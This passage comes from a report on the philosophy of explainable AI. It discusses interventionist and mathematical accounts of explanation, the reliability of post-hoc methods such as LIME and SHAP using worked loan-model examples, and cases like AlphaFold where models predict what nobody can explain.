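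A log of the nurse's run contains no answers to such questions, because it records only what happened. The weights, together with the rule for using them, determine what the network would have done with any other record. Räz points out that a complete description of the function implies all of these answers, even when it is too complex for anyone to take in. This seems to support Erasmus and colleagues, since it holds however many weights there are.

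Erasmus and colleagues nevertheless decline to use Woodward's account. They object that he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying" than the older models of explanation require, and they do not think these qualities affect whether something is explainable. That is a weak reason to avoid his account, because whether the nurse's score would rise if she had fewer late payments does not depend on whether anyone finds the answer satisfying. Páez thinks Woodward's approach would suit networks better than the four models Erasmus and colleagues chose.

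### Explaining a mathematical object

Woodward's account is about causes, but Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a machine learning model, strictly speaking, contains no causes. The model approximates a mathematical function, and people who ask about its behaviour want to know about that function. The model is also software, which Buijsman regards as an abstract specification that different computers can carry out. The bank could move its network to a new computer without changing the model, although all the physical causes would be different.

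He thinks interventionists can keep most of their account if they replace causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that one thing would have been different if another had been. Woodward requires an intervention to

- change the chosen variable,
- override everything else that normally sets it,
- affect the outcome only through that variable, and
- be independent of other influences on the outcome.

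Holding h₂ at zero meets all four conditions without reference to causes. It stops the inputs from affecting h₂, leaves h₁ unchanged and can change the output only through h₂.

Counterfactuals are harder to make sense of in mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman cites a proposal by Baron and colleagues to evaluate such claims by considering which impossible situations are most similar to reality. Counterfactuals about networks are usually easier to evaluate, because an engineer can run the network on a different input and see what happens.

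A mathematical account also faces the flagpole problem. An equation has no direction, so it is not obvious why the inputs should explain the output rather than the reverse. One suggestion is that an input fixes the output, while several inputs may produce the same output. For example, an output of 1 from the exclusive-or network fits two rows of the table. But existing programs can search for the smallest change to an input that would produce a given output. They can return a single answer, so there may be definite counterfactuals in both directions.

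Buijsman's solution is to look at the order in which any computer has to run the program. The input comes first and the output last, and changing the output by hand would not change the input. In the same way, the training data come before the finished model, so they can help explain it. He gives the example of a face recognition system that worked much worse for people with darker skin because most of the faces in its training data had light skin. The gap shrank considerably after developers made the data more representative.

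Other mathematical explanations do not describe a calculation at all. Buijsman calls them explanations by constraint, after Marc Lange, and one of his examples is a 2016 theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about measures of fairness. A simple version applies to the bank. Suppose 10% of one group of applicants will default and 30% of another, and in both groups the model flags 80% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else. It then flags 17% of the first group and 31% of the second. In general,

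share flagged = F + b × (T − F)

where b is the share of the group who will default, T is the share of those defaulters the model flags and F is the share of the others it flags. If T and F are the same for both groups but b differs, the shares flagged can be equal only when T equals F. In that case the model flags people who will repay as often as people who will default, which makes it useless.

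A derivation from the weights could show that this model flags 17% of one group and 31% of the other, but not that every useful model with equal error rates must also flag the two groups unequally. The theorem explains that without using the weights. A regulator who asked why the bank had not fixed the disparity by retraining would therefore learn more from the theorem than from all 21,100 weights.

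### How the score came about, and why this feature

The derivation takes the weights as given, so it cannot explain why the network has them. Both exclusive-or networks give the right answers, but deriving those answers would not explain why one network counts while the other compares. Similarly, a calculation might show that late payments relative to the age of the account lowered the nurse's score by 0.2, but it would not explain why the network uses that combination. The engineer would have to look at the loan records and the training to explain that.

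Erasmus and colleagues could say that this is a different thing to explain. That is a fair defence of the derivation, but it narrows their claim that networks are explainable. When people ask for explainable AI, they may well want to know why the model uses a feature.

Räz's classification of explanations separates these questions. The engineer can use the trained model to explain a single score without considering its training. To explain why the model computes this function and not another, she may also need to consider the training. Some theoretical results are another kind of explanation. For example, mathematicians have proved that networks can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Räz says this explains how a network could learn a task but not how it actually does, because training may not find the weights that the proof describes.

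He therefore defends pluralism, the view that there is more than one kind of explanation for what a machine learning model does. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of scientific explanation, although he warns that this alone does not show that explanations in machine learning must vary. He hopes researchers will eventually identify a limited set of reasonable questions and acceptable answers to each, but nobody has done so yet.

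Under pluralism, some answers are still wrong. If the nurse asks for the smallest change to her record that would get her the loan, the correct answer depends on which records the network approves. But in asking this, she takes the network as given, and Räz suggests that it may be better to ask whether the bank should use a different model.

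## Can a simplified account of a model explain it?

The bank's engineer already has a complete account of the nurse's score, in the form of 21,100 weights, but neither she nor the nurse can take it in. An account short enough to take in has to leave out most of the calculation and may misstate some of it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat this as a trade-off. They cite Søgaard's proposal to look for the account that minimises

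mismatch with the model + λ × size of the account

If λ is zero, the best account is the model itself. A larger λ favours shorter accounts that match the model less well. For some models, there may be no value of λ that gives an account both short enough to understand and accurate enough to trust.

Much of explainable AI (XAI) tries to strike this balance with post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Two common kinds need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can treat it as a black box.

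### Fitting a line near one applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model near a single input:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run the original model on each copy and note the score.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, to these scores, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original.
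4. Report the features with the largest weights.

The small loan network from earlier in the report is a good test case, because we know its formula:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × max(0, 2 × income − 1.5 × debts) − 0.4 × max(0, debts − income)

An applicant with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.6 scores 0.51. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose we vary only her debts and weight every copy equally. If the copies have debts of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, the best line is 1.2 − 1.15 × debts. If we spread them out to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the best line is about 0.97 − 0.71 × debts.

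| Debts | Network's score | Line from close copies | Line from spread-out copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The line from close copies is exactly right near the applicant's record but far too low at debts of 1.0. The line from spread-out copies is roughly right everywhere, but it understates how much a small change in debts would affect her. Someone has to choose how much the copies should differ from her record, which changes the apparent importance of her debts from 1.15 to 0.71.

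### Finding the smallest change

Counterfactual methods, such as one Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, search for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.60 or more, so it refuses this applicant. She could get the loan by raising her income from 0.5 to 0.565, by cutting her debts from 0.6 to 0.52, or by both raising her income to 0.54 and cutting her debts to 0.57.

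The smallest change depends on how the program measures distance. By straight-line distance, the combined change is 0.05, while the others are 0.065 and 0.08. A program that can change only one figure would recommend the higher income, even if she could pay off some debt more easily than she could get a raise.

We can check any of these answers by running the network on the altered record. The fitted lines are less dependable. The line from spread-out copies reaches 0.60 at debts of about 0.527, but if an applicant paid her debts down to that level, the network would give her 0.594 and the bank would refuse her again.

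The counterfactual answer is correct but narrow. It gives her one way to get the loan without explaining how the network treats debts in general or which of her figures contributed most to the 0.51.

### Must an explanation be true?

Most philosophers of science hold that explanation is factive, meaning that both the explanation and the claim it explains must be true. Otherwise, we would have to accept that chemists once explained fire by saying that burning things release a substance called phlogiston.

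Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can meet this condition for the decisions of many opaque models. We can truthfully describe a deep network's general design, but this does not explain a particular decision, and he thinks that inspecting all the weights does not help either. He also points out that training involves randomness, but this is a weak reason because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same record the same score every time. The weights also provide a true derivation of the score, even if nobody can follow it. His argument is more convincing if limited to accounts people can grasp.

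In a later chapter, Páez supports this conclusion with Rudin's argument that a simplified model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, we would not need the original.

Rudin's argument applies to simplified models that stand in for the original, but not to every short statement about the original. "With debts of 0.52, you would have got the loan" and "between debts of 0.55 and 0.65, each extra 0.01 lowers your score by 0.0115" are both true, though they leave out nearly everything about the network. The line fitted to close copies of the applicant's record violates the factivity condition only when someone uses it too far from that record.

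Páez would not count the statement about debts of 0.52 as an explanation. He thinks that to explain an outcome we have to say why it happened, and that a statement about what would have changed it is only hypothetical. The two are much harder to separate on Woodward's interventionist account, in which we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on.

### Understanding without strict truth

Páez recommends that XAI aim for understanding instead of explanation, because understanding may not have to be factive (based entirely on true claims). Some philosophers require only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that scientists understand the world partly through models that are false but "true enough" for a purpose. Páez compares these models to a subway map, which distorts distances and the positions of tunnels but has to show the right lines, stations and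 connections. A simplified model of a neural network could be useful in the same way if its users know where it is reliable.

He gives two further reasons for changing the goal. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never become an expert in machine learning, so an account has to suit what the model's users know. And an explanation may not be enough to make people trust a model, since trust also depends on what they stand to lose.

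In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Fleisher also defends post-hoc methods. He argues that they can misrepresent a model and still help people understand it, as idealised scientific models do. Physicists, for example, often treat gas molecules as points that do not attract one another.

The comparison is fair, but physicists know a good deal about why their assumption is harmless at low pressure and when it fails. An engineer who fits a line to a large network often doesn't know these things about her line. She can measure the line's errors on the copies she has tried, but the network may behave differently just beyond them.

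It also matters which part of an account is false. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone believes vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, and so does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say she therefore doesn't understand the collapse.

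Both judgements seem right. A line that puts the effect of debts at 1.1 instead of 1.15 is like Newton's theory, because the error hardly matters. An account that attributes the nurse's lower score to her debts, when the network lowered it because of her postcode, is like the story about vandals. Idealisation can justify a rough number, but not naming the wrong feature to someone who wants to know which feature counted against her.

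Páez doubts that post-hoc methods alone can provide even this sort of understanding. Changing a few inputs and watching the output gives only a weak basis for generalising, whereas someone who understands how the model works can reason about untried cases. He concludes that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the whole model. The table of debts supports him to some extent, since the three close copies do not show that the effect of debts becomes much weaker above 0.67.

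### Are incomplete reasons good enough?

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli is less worried about incomplete accounts. He argues that people who want to know whether a decision was justified can often judge this from a short account in terms of something like beliefs and goals.

He bases this on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. A chess player can predict a program's moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without considering its code. Zerilli does not claim that such programs literally have beliefs. For a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the equivalent of a belief might be a rule it has learned, such as "high risk if the offence is above 8 on a scale of seriousness and the prisoner is over 21".

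Zerilli has three arguments for accepting simplified accounts. First, a machine that takes over a human job should normally meet the same standard as the person who did it before. We accept a judge's stated reasons without scanning the judge's brain, which is at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Second, short accounts are easier to use. If a council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from its two or three main reasons than from a record of every member's brain activity. Third, if an account correctly predicts what a system will do in new cases, that is evidence that the factors it cites really influenced the system.

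The last argument needs a stricter test than ordinary prediction. Suppose the bank's network marks down everyone from one postcode, where 95% of applicants have rented their homes for less than two years, compared with only 5% of applicants elsewhere. An account based on short tenancies would correctly predict whether an applicant is marked down 95% of the time, even though tenancy length has no effect. An applicant who relied on it would miss a possible case of discrimination. The engineer could expose the mistake by changing only the tenancy length in some records and running the network again.

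This possibility also weakens the comparison with people. An engineer can change one input to a network and rerun it in seconds, but nobody can put a judge back in the same state of mind and change one fact about the defendant. It therefore seems reasonable to expect better evidence for an account of a network than for an account of a person.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation and that the comparison with human decisions only sets a default. He also does not think prediction alone is enough, since someone could predict a system perfectly by simulating it and still not understand why it acts as it does.

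### Different people need different accounts

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that the right explanation depends on who is asking. He adapts a framework that David Marr developed for studying the mind and brain, and uses a bank's loan model as his example.

| Question | Who usually asks | What an answer might cover |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | The clerk who enters the data | The format for a date of birth, and which output to pass on |
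| Why does it do that? | The loan officer, the applicant or a regulator | The facts about borrowers that the score reflects, such as low income or a foreign place of birth |
| How does it do it? | The engineer | The intermediate steps and what they represent |
| Where does it happen? | The hardware engineer, and sometimes a regulator | The chip that carries out a step, or the country where the data are |

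People can answer the "why" question by looking at the world as well as inside the model. Zednik uses an old and probably invented story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks in the photographs were in sunny weather and all the enemy tanks were under clouds, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap, which highlights the most influential parts of an image, would probably have revealed the clouds. Before firing at a tank, an army officer needs to know that the network relies on the weather, but does not need to know its weights.

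An engineer who wants to improve a network needs to know how it works. Zednik describes a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that worked out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before going on, which gives an intermediate result of −1 after the 3, or it could keep a running total and switch plus and minus signs where necessary, which gives 6 at the same point. The researchers trained a second network to read these intermediate results from the first network's units, and the readings fitted the running total better. The running total is a short account of a process spread over many units, but Zednik notes that the technique does not show how to change that process.

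Zednik's framework eases the dilemma because no single account has to satisfy everyone. But each account still has to be accurate about what it covers. Zednik warns that when the highlighted features mean nothing to people, simpler approximations such as LIME may help but may also misrepresent the model.

### Do the methods describe the model?

Some post-hoc explanations have little to do with the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for trained networks with maps for networks of the same design with random weights. An untrained network has not learned to recognise anything, so the maps should look different. According to Schuster and Boge, they were strikingly similar for most of the methods. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a map might conclude that the network had recognised the bird, even though the outline came mainly from the photograph.

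Schuster and Boge cite several other failures:

- When researchers shifted all the input values by a constant without changing a network's predictions, several methods attributed those predictions to the wrong parts of the input.
- Rudin presented a case in which nearly the same saliency map went with two completely different predictions.
- In a comparison of many methods, none always gave similar explanations for similar inputs. Methods that use gradients did better than methods that use only inputs and outputs.
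- Some studies found that LIME and another popular method, SHAP, rarely agreed.

Disagreement does not always mean that one method has made a mistake. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the features that contributed to it. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 0.6 and debts of 0.4, and therefore scores 0.80. We can change these two figures to the refused applicant's 0.5 and 0.6 one at a time, in either order:

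| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Debts, then income | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Average | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The averages add up to −0.29, the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.51, and debts account for more of it than income does. But a model fitted close to her record would have weights of 1.4 on income and −1.15 on debts, which makes income look more important. Both results are correct, because her debts did more to put her below the average applicant, while a small change in income would now do more to raise her score. If the bank sent her either list of "most important features" without explaining what "important" meant, she could easily misread it.

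With a network this small, we can compare each method with the formula. For a large network, researchers usually lack what Schuster and Boge call the ground truth, a correct explanation to compare with. They quote the complaint that developers often choose a property their own method does well on and then judge other methods by it. Looking inside the network does not necessarily solve the problem, because researchers who trace circuits can find several circuits that pass the same test.

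### Agreement as evidence

Schuster and Boge propose judging explanations by their robustness, borrowing an idea scientists use when they cannot check a result directly. If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, that result is less likely to come from a weakness in any one of them.

They begin with each method separately. A robust method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones:

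if distance(case 1, case 2) < ε, then distance(explanation 1, explanation 2) < δ

if distance(case 1, case 2) > ε′, then distance(explanation 1, explanation 2) > δ′

A "case" is an input together with the model's output, and the limits depend on the context. The condition about different cases rules out methods that give the same explanation for everything. Some saliency maps came close to this, since they were nearly the same for trained and untrained networks. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, because two different cases may sometimes have the same explanation. Similar conditions apply to explanations of whole models.

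Researchers would then compare the methods that pass. Methods with the same goal should agree when applied to the same case, but not when applied to very different cases. Two methods that always highlight the middle of a photograph would fail the second condition. Comparing only methods with the same goal also avoids a misleading comparison between the Shapley values and the fitted weights for the loan applicant.

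Schuster and Boge treat these criteria as necessary for trusting an explanation, but not as proof that it is correct. They may not even be necessary. In the small loan network, applicants with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.66 or 0.68 have similar records and similar scores, 0.44 and 0.43. But one hidden unit switches off between them, which changes the effective weight on debts from −1.15 to −0.4. A faithful account of how each score responds to debts has to change abruptly too, so it would fail the condition about similar cases unless the limit were very generous. A line fitted to spread-out copies would pass more easily because it hides the change.

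Networks with thousands of such units have many of these boundaries, so stability and faithfulness may often conflict. Schuster and Boge ran no experiments, and they leave later studies to measure how closely robustness correlates with correctness on problems where researchers know the right explanation.

### Putting an explanation at risk

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that scientists who want to use XAI to explain something should turn its output into a hypothesis that further evidence could count against, rather than rely on agreement alone.

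The history of scurvy illustrates the danger of a plausible but untested account. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and no one knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The claim that citrus juice cures scurvy had fitted the early successes, but it didn't specify what in the juice mattered. Scientists could explain the failures only after they identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

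To compare hypotheses, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The measure runs from −1, when H perfectly explains the absence of the evidence, to 1, when H perfectly explains the evidence. A good way to test rival hypotheses is to look for evidence that one explains well and the other does not.

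One of their examples is a 2022 study by Schuhmacher and colleagues, who trained a network to detect tumours in images of tissue and mapped the regions that mattered most to its output. The highlighted regions might have been merely bright rather than tumours, so the researchers stained the tissue to find the tumours independently. The results were consistent with the maps.

To see why this experiment was useful, suppose, with invented numbers, that the two hypotheses are equally likely at first and are the only possibilities. The stain has a 90% chance of matching the map if the network responds to tumours and a 20% chance if it responds to brightness. A match then raises the probability of the tumour hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.82, while a mismatch lowers it to 0.11. The measure is 0.76 for the tumour hypothesis and −0.66 for brightness. If the chance of a match were 90% under both hypotheses,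 the experiment could not distinguish them.

Boge and Mosig point out that this study explains the network's classifications, not the tumours themselves. They prefer a 2021 study by Feldmann and colleagues, who trained collections of decision trees to predict which chemical compounds act on two biological targets instead of one. Shapley values suggested that, for some pairs of targets, the models relied on whether a compound contained the structure of caffeine. The models also misclassified nearly all of the few single-target compounds that contained this structure, which supported that interpretation.

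That evidence concerned the models, so the researchers searched the literature to find out whether caffeine also mattered in chemistry. They found independent studies in which a different group of caffeine compounds acted on both targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that the link was real. They also suggest a more demanding test, comparing many varied compounds with and without the caffeine structure.

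The statement "These models rely on the caffeine structure" leaves out almost everything about how the trees reach their predictions, but it is clear enough that a test could have shown it to be false, and it passed one. It avoids the dilemma by claiming very little. Testing cannot resolve the dilemma for every decision, though, because a test can only show whether a short account is right, and some decisions may have no short account that is right.

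In the same way, the engineer could test whether late payments relative to the age of the account led to the nurse's refusal. If they did, improving only those figures should reverse the refusal, and changing the postcode should not. An explanation that passed these tests would give the nurse a true reason, even though it left out most of the calculation. But if her score came from thousands of small effects with no common pattern, every short explanation would fail, and the bank would have to choose between a refusal it cannot explain and a simpler model.

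## What happens when a model predicts something nobody can explain?

Suppose the engineer's tests show that the bank's network refused the nurse because of her late payments relative to the age of her account. She then finds in the records of past borrowers that people with this pattern defaulted unusually often, even when their income and debts were unremarkable. She can now explain the refusal, but neither she nor any economist she asks can explain why these borrowers default so often.

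The pattern of defaults is an explanandum (something to be explained) without an explanans (something that explains it). Such cases arise when a model correctly predicts something, or helps to establish that it happens, and nobody has an explanation of why it happens. Most philosophers hold that an explanandum has to be true. If they are right, someone has to confirm a prediction before what it describes can count as an explanandum. Boge gives the example of SPINN, a network that picked out possible pulsars (spinning stars that send out regular pulses) from astronomical data. Astronomers counted four of them as discoveries only after further observations.

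### The shape of a protein and the way it folds

The best-known case is AlphaFold2, a deep network from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists struggled for decades to work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020, AlphaFold2 succeeded in an international test of prediction methods. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, put the average overlap between its predictions and the shapes found by experiment at about 90%.

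They also quote an objection made that year by Greg Bowman, who directed Folding@home, a project in which the public helps simulate proteins. He pointed out that AlphaFold doesn't explain how proteins fold. He listed other questions it left open, such as which parts of a folded protein move, how this movement lets proteins pass on information, and how to design drugs that turn a protein off.

A rough calculation shows why the folding process needs its own explanation. If a chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, and each link can settle into three positions, the chain has 3⁹⁹ possible shapes, or about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷. At a trillion shapes per second, it would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all. Many real proteins fold in a second or less, so something must guide the process, and a correct description of the final shape does not identify it.

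AlphaFold2 might still help to explain why a protein has one shape and not another. Biologists could change one amino acid in the sequence, run the network again and see whether the predicted shape changes. If experiments confirmed the result, the biologists would have learned something about what the shape depends on, which is part of an explanation on Woodward's account. But they would have learned nothing about how the chain folds into that shape.

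Boge and colleagues allow that the network may contain an image of the folding mechanism somewhere in the activity of its units. But someone would have to find it, and the network's own workings also need explaining. Biologists who want to explain folding may therefore have to explain the model first.

### Why the explanation goes missing

Scientists could predict things they couldn't explain long before machine learning. Around 1890, the physicist Johannes Rydberg published a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off:

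1/λ = R × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant of about 0.01097 per nanometre, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. When n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, a red line in hydrogen's spectrum. When n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 4, it gives 486 nanometres, a blue-green line. Nobody knew why the formula worked until 1913, when Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies and gives off light when it drops from one to another.

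For more than 20 years, nobody could explain the hydrogen lines. But physicists could see the formula, and its squares and whole numbers gave them an exact pattern to explain.

Machine learning usually provides neither a theory of the mechanism behind the data nor a pattern that people can read. Srećković and colleagues attribute the missing explanation to both "theory-agnostic" modelling and opacity. Familiar examples help separate their effects.

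| | Built from a theory of the phenomenon | Built without one |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the model | Newton's laws applied to Mars | Rydberg's formula |
| People can't follow the model | A large weather simulation | A deep network that predicts the weather |

Nobody can follow every step of a large weather simulation, but physicists know that it contains the equations of fluid motion because someone wrote them into the code. A model can therefore be opaque and still have an explanans (the laws and facts that do the explaining). Rydberg's formula has no explanans, although anyone can follow it. It seems that a machine learning model lacks an explanans because nobody put a theory into it, and that its opacity then hides clues that could help someone find one.

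Srećković and colleagues contrast machine learning with standard statistical models, which include theoretical assumptions as well as data. A statistician might suspect that losing a job causes people to default, and build a model in which the risk rises with each month out of work. If the assumption is right, we can learn something about a cause from the weight on those months.

The contrast is real, but it does not match the division between statistics and machine learning exactly. Buijsman (2023) notes that even linear regression counts as machine learning in a broad sense, and reserves the term for methods with many parameters and nonlinearity, such as deep networks. Statisticians also fit curves without any theory. Beisbart points out in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that fitting a bell curve to people's heights does not explain their distribution. The curve's parameters, the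 average and the spread, have clear meanings, but they describe the data, not what makes people tall. An explanation depends on whether someone has made an assumption about causes, and whether it is true.

If the predictions are reliable, scientists might decide they can do without explanations. Srećković and colleagues reply that explanations are also valuable because they satisfy curiosity and help people understand and cope with a complex world. They expect science to split into a branch that only predicts and a branch that keeps looking for explanations. Bowman's questions suggest that the split could not be complete, since a biologist who wants to turn a protein off may need to know more than its shape. An explanation can also help people see when a prediction is about to fail. For example, a navy that knew about vitamin C would not have boiled its lemon juice, because boiling destroys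 the vitamin that prevents scurvy.

### Is any model free of theory?

One objection is that people always put some theory into a model. The detectors at a particle collider produce electrical signals, and physicists use theory to turn these into tracks, energies and momenta before giving them to a network. The detectors also produce far too much data to store, so an automatic system selects which collisions to keep, using criteria based on hypotheses about physics. Beisbart adds that people who train a network must understand their data well to prepare it properly. The bank also relied on assumptions about which facts were relevant when it chose to record its customers' debts.

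This is a good objection to the idea that data can be interpreted without theory, but it doesn't supply the missing explanans. Someone who includes air pressure in the data has assumed that pressure is relevant to the weather, but hasn't assumed anything about how a storm forms. A model can assume no theory of a mechanism even if people used a lot of theory to collect its data.

The objection is stronger as a warning about discoveries. A network can only find patterns in what people chose to measure and keep. If the collider's selection system throws away every trace of an unexpected particle, no network trained on the remaining data will find it.

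### Weights that stand for nothing

Boge argues that a network doesn't explain what it predicts, because most of its parts have no assigned meaning. He compares it with the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring:

acceleration = −γ × velocity − ω² × X

X is the distance of the weight from its resting position, γ is the friction, and ω sets how fast the weight would bounce without friction. A chemist could use the same equation for a concentration that rises and falls around a normal level, with X as the difference from that level and γ as whatever makes the swings die down. Each symbol stands for something in both cases, so people can use the equation to reason about springs or chemicals.

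People assign meanings only to a network's inputs and outputs, not to the weights in between. Boge calls such models instrumental because they can be useful for prediction even when most of their parts represent nothing.

Researchers can often find out what a unit does, but understanding every unit in a network does not necessarily explain what the network predicts. We know what both hidden units do in the exclusive-or network that counts and corrects, and the network predicts perfectly whether the staircase light is on. But it does not explain why the light is on, because nothing in the staircase counts anything. In the usual wiring, two wires run between the switches, and current flows when both switches connect to the same wire.

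Boge's claim therefore holds even for some networks that are not opaque. It also doesn't depend on whether a model is realistic. In 1971, Thomas Schelling published a model of segregated housing in which black and white dots on a grid stand for people from two groups. A dot moves if too few of its neighbours are the same colour. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours eventually produces separate black and white areas. The model is unrealistic, but it shows one way segregation could arise because its dots represent people and its rule represents a preference. A network that accurately predicted where people move might not explain how segregation could arise.

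Boge does think that people can learn about the world from a network, in three steps:

1. Before training, they decide what the inputs and outputs stand for.
2. They establish what the trained network represents.
3. They use other knowledge to connect this to a mechanism.

Suppose physicists train a network on equal numbers of simulated collisions with and without a hypothetical particle, and its scores are accurate, so that 80% of the simulated collisions scored 0.8 contain the particle. A score of 0.8 is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely for a collision with the particle as for one without it. The score has this meaning because the physicists labelled the simulations. If unusually many real collisions score highly, the theory behind the labels already provides a possible explanation, which is that the particle exists and decays as the theory describes.

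### When nobody has the right concept

Physicists can also search without labels, using a network called an autoencoder. It squeezes each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training minimises the difference between the two:

error = |original − rebuilt copy|²

Most of the records are ordinary, so the network mainly learns to rebuild ordinary ones, and a large error marks a record as unusual. Boge describes a 2020 test by Farina and colleagues, who found that an autoencoder could still detect anomalies when its training data contained some, as long as there weren't too many. Physicists could therefore look for new particles without a theory of what they are looking for.

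Suppose the autoencoder flags 300 collisions and nobody has made a mistake with the detector. The large errors show that the collisions are unusual, but not what produced them. Physicists could check which measurements the network rebuilt worst, though each value might be normal and only the combination unusual. They could also adjust existing theories to see whether one fits, or ask whether they have misunderstood the ordinary collisions.

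If all this fails, scientists may need concepts that nobody has yet. Boge points out that new concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday introduced magnetic lines of force to make sense of his experiments and took two decades to work the idea out fully. The findings that Bohr tried to explain eventually led to quantum theory, which needed mathematics that most physicists of the time did not know. A scientist who uses existing concepts to interpret a network's discovery may misinterpret it.

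Boge calls this the deep learning predicament. He expects the gap between discovery and explanation to be widest when scientists are exploring without much guidance from theory, they use a network trained without labels, the network finds something unexpected, and understanding the finding requires radically new concepts. He doesn't claim this is bound to happen, and he accepts that someone may come up with the right idea.

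He calls the possible gap unprecedented, which needs some defence, because physicists were making discoveries they couldn't explain before they used neural networks. When they discovered the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" But they could measure its mass and charge, so they knew which facts a theory had to account for. With an autoencoder, what-opacity can mean that scientists know 300 collisions belong together but don't know what the collisions have in common.

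### Discovering a fact and explaining it

An opaque model may still help scientists decide where to look. Beisbart, citing a 2023 paper by the philosopher Eamon Duede, distinguishes discovering a claim from justifying it. He considers it uncontroversial that deep networks are useful for discovery, but justifying a claim requires more.

Boge describes how, in 2019, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a small language network on the text of scientific papers and used it to suggest new thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. To test the method, they trained it only on papers published before a chosen date. Between 20% and 45% of its top 50 suggestions were discovered to be thermoelectric over the following 3 to 18 years. The network's opacity does little harm here because researchers can measure whether a material works without knowing why the network suggested it.

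However, the measurement only justifies the claim that the material turns heat into electricity. It doesn't explain why, so an independent test of a network's suggestion may leave scientists with another fact to explain. They can probably use existing physics to explain a thermoelectric material, but they may have no theory that explains the 300 collisions.

### Is opacity really the obstacle?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, rather than a model's complexity or opacity, limits how much people can understand with the model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart (2024), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, divide her position into two claims: to understand phenomena with machine learning models, scientists need suitable links between the models and the phenomena,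 and they don't need to understand the models better than they do now.

The staircase network supports the first claim, because we understand the network completely and still can't use it to explain the light. We lack evidence that anything in the staircase corresponds to counting. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* makes a similar point about a DeepMind model that predicts when patients' kidneys will get worse. Existing warning systems use substances such as creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and so rest on assumptions about causes. DeepMind's model instead searches for regularities among a vast number of variables. The paper notes that people may be unable to say why even a very simple model predicts well if neither theory nor evidence connects it to the disease.

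The second claim is harder to defend. In a passage that Boge quotes, Sullivan observes that people can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing which programming language he used, or even whether he used a computer or a chessboard. But everyone who learns from the model knows its rule, that dots move when too few of their neighbours are like them. In Creel's terms, they have functional transparency and lack only structural transparency. Doctors may know the kidney network's programming language and every line of its code, but nobody can state its rule.

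Suppose 50 hospitals confirm the kidney network's predictions. Doctors would then have excellent evidence that it tracks something about kidneys, but they still wouldn't know which of its many variables matter, or why. Beisbart makes the general objection that strong evidence that a network tracks correlations may not help at all with explanations. Sullivan could reply that the network has to be linked to the causes of the disease, not just to correlations. But then doctors would have to know which parts of the network to link to which causes, and they couldn't find that out without making the network less opaque.

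Räz and Beisbart also object, as Beisbart later summarised it, that Sullivan leaves out how-actually explanations, which describe how something did come about. Schelling's model of segregation gives a how-possibly explanation, which describes one way segregation could have come about. Deep Patient, another of Sullivan's examples, is a network that predicts diseases from health records. It may direct doctors to factors worth investigating, but a doctor who has only its prediction doesn't understand why a particular patient is ill.

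### What would a scientist have to know?

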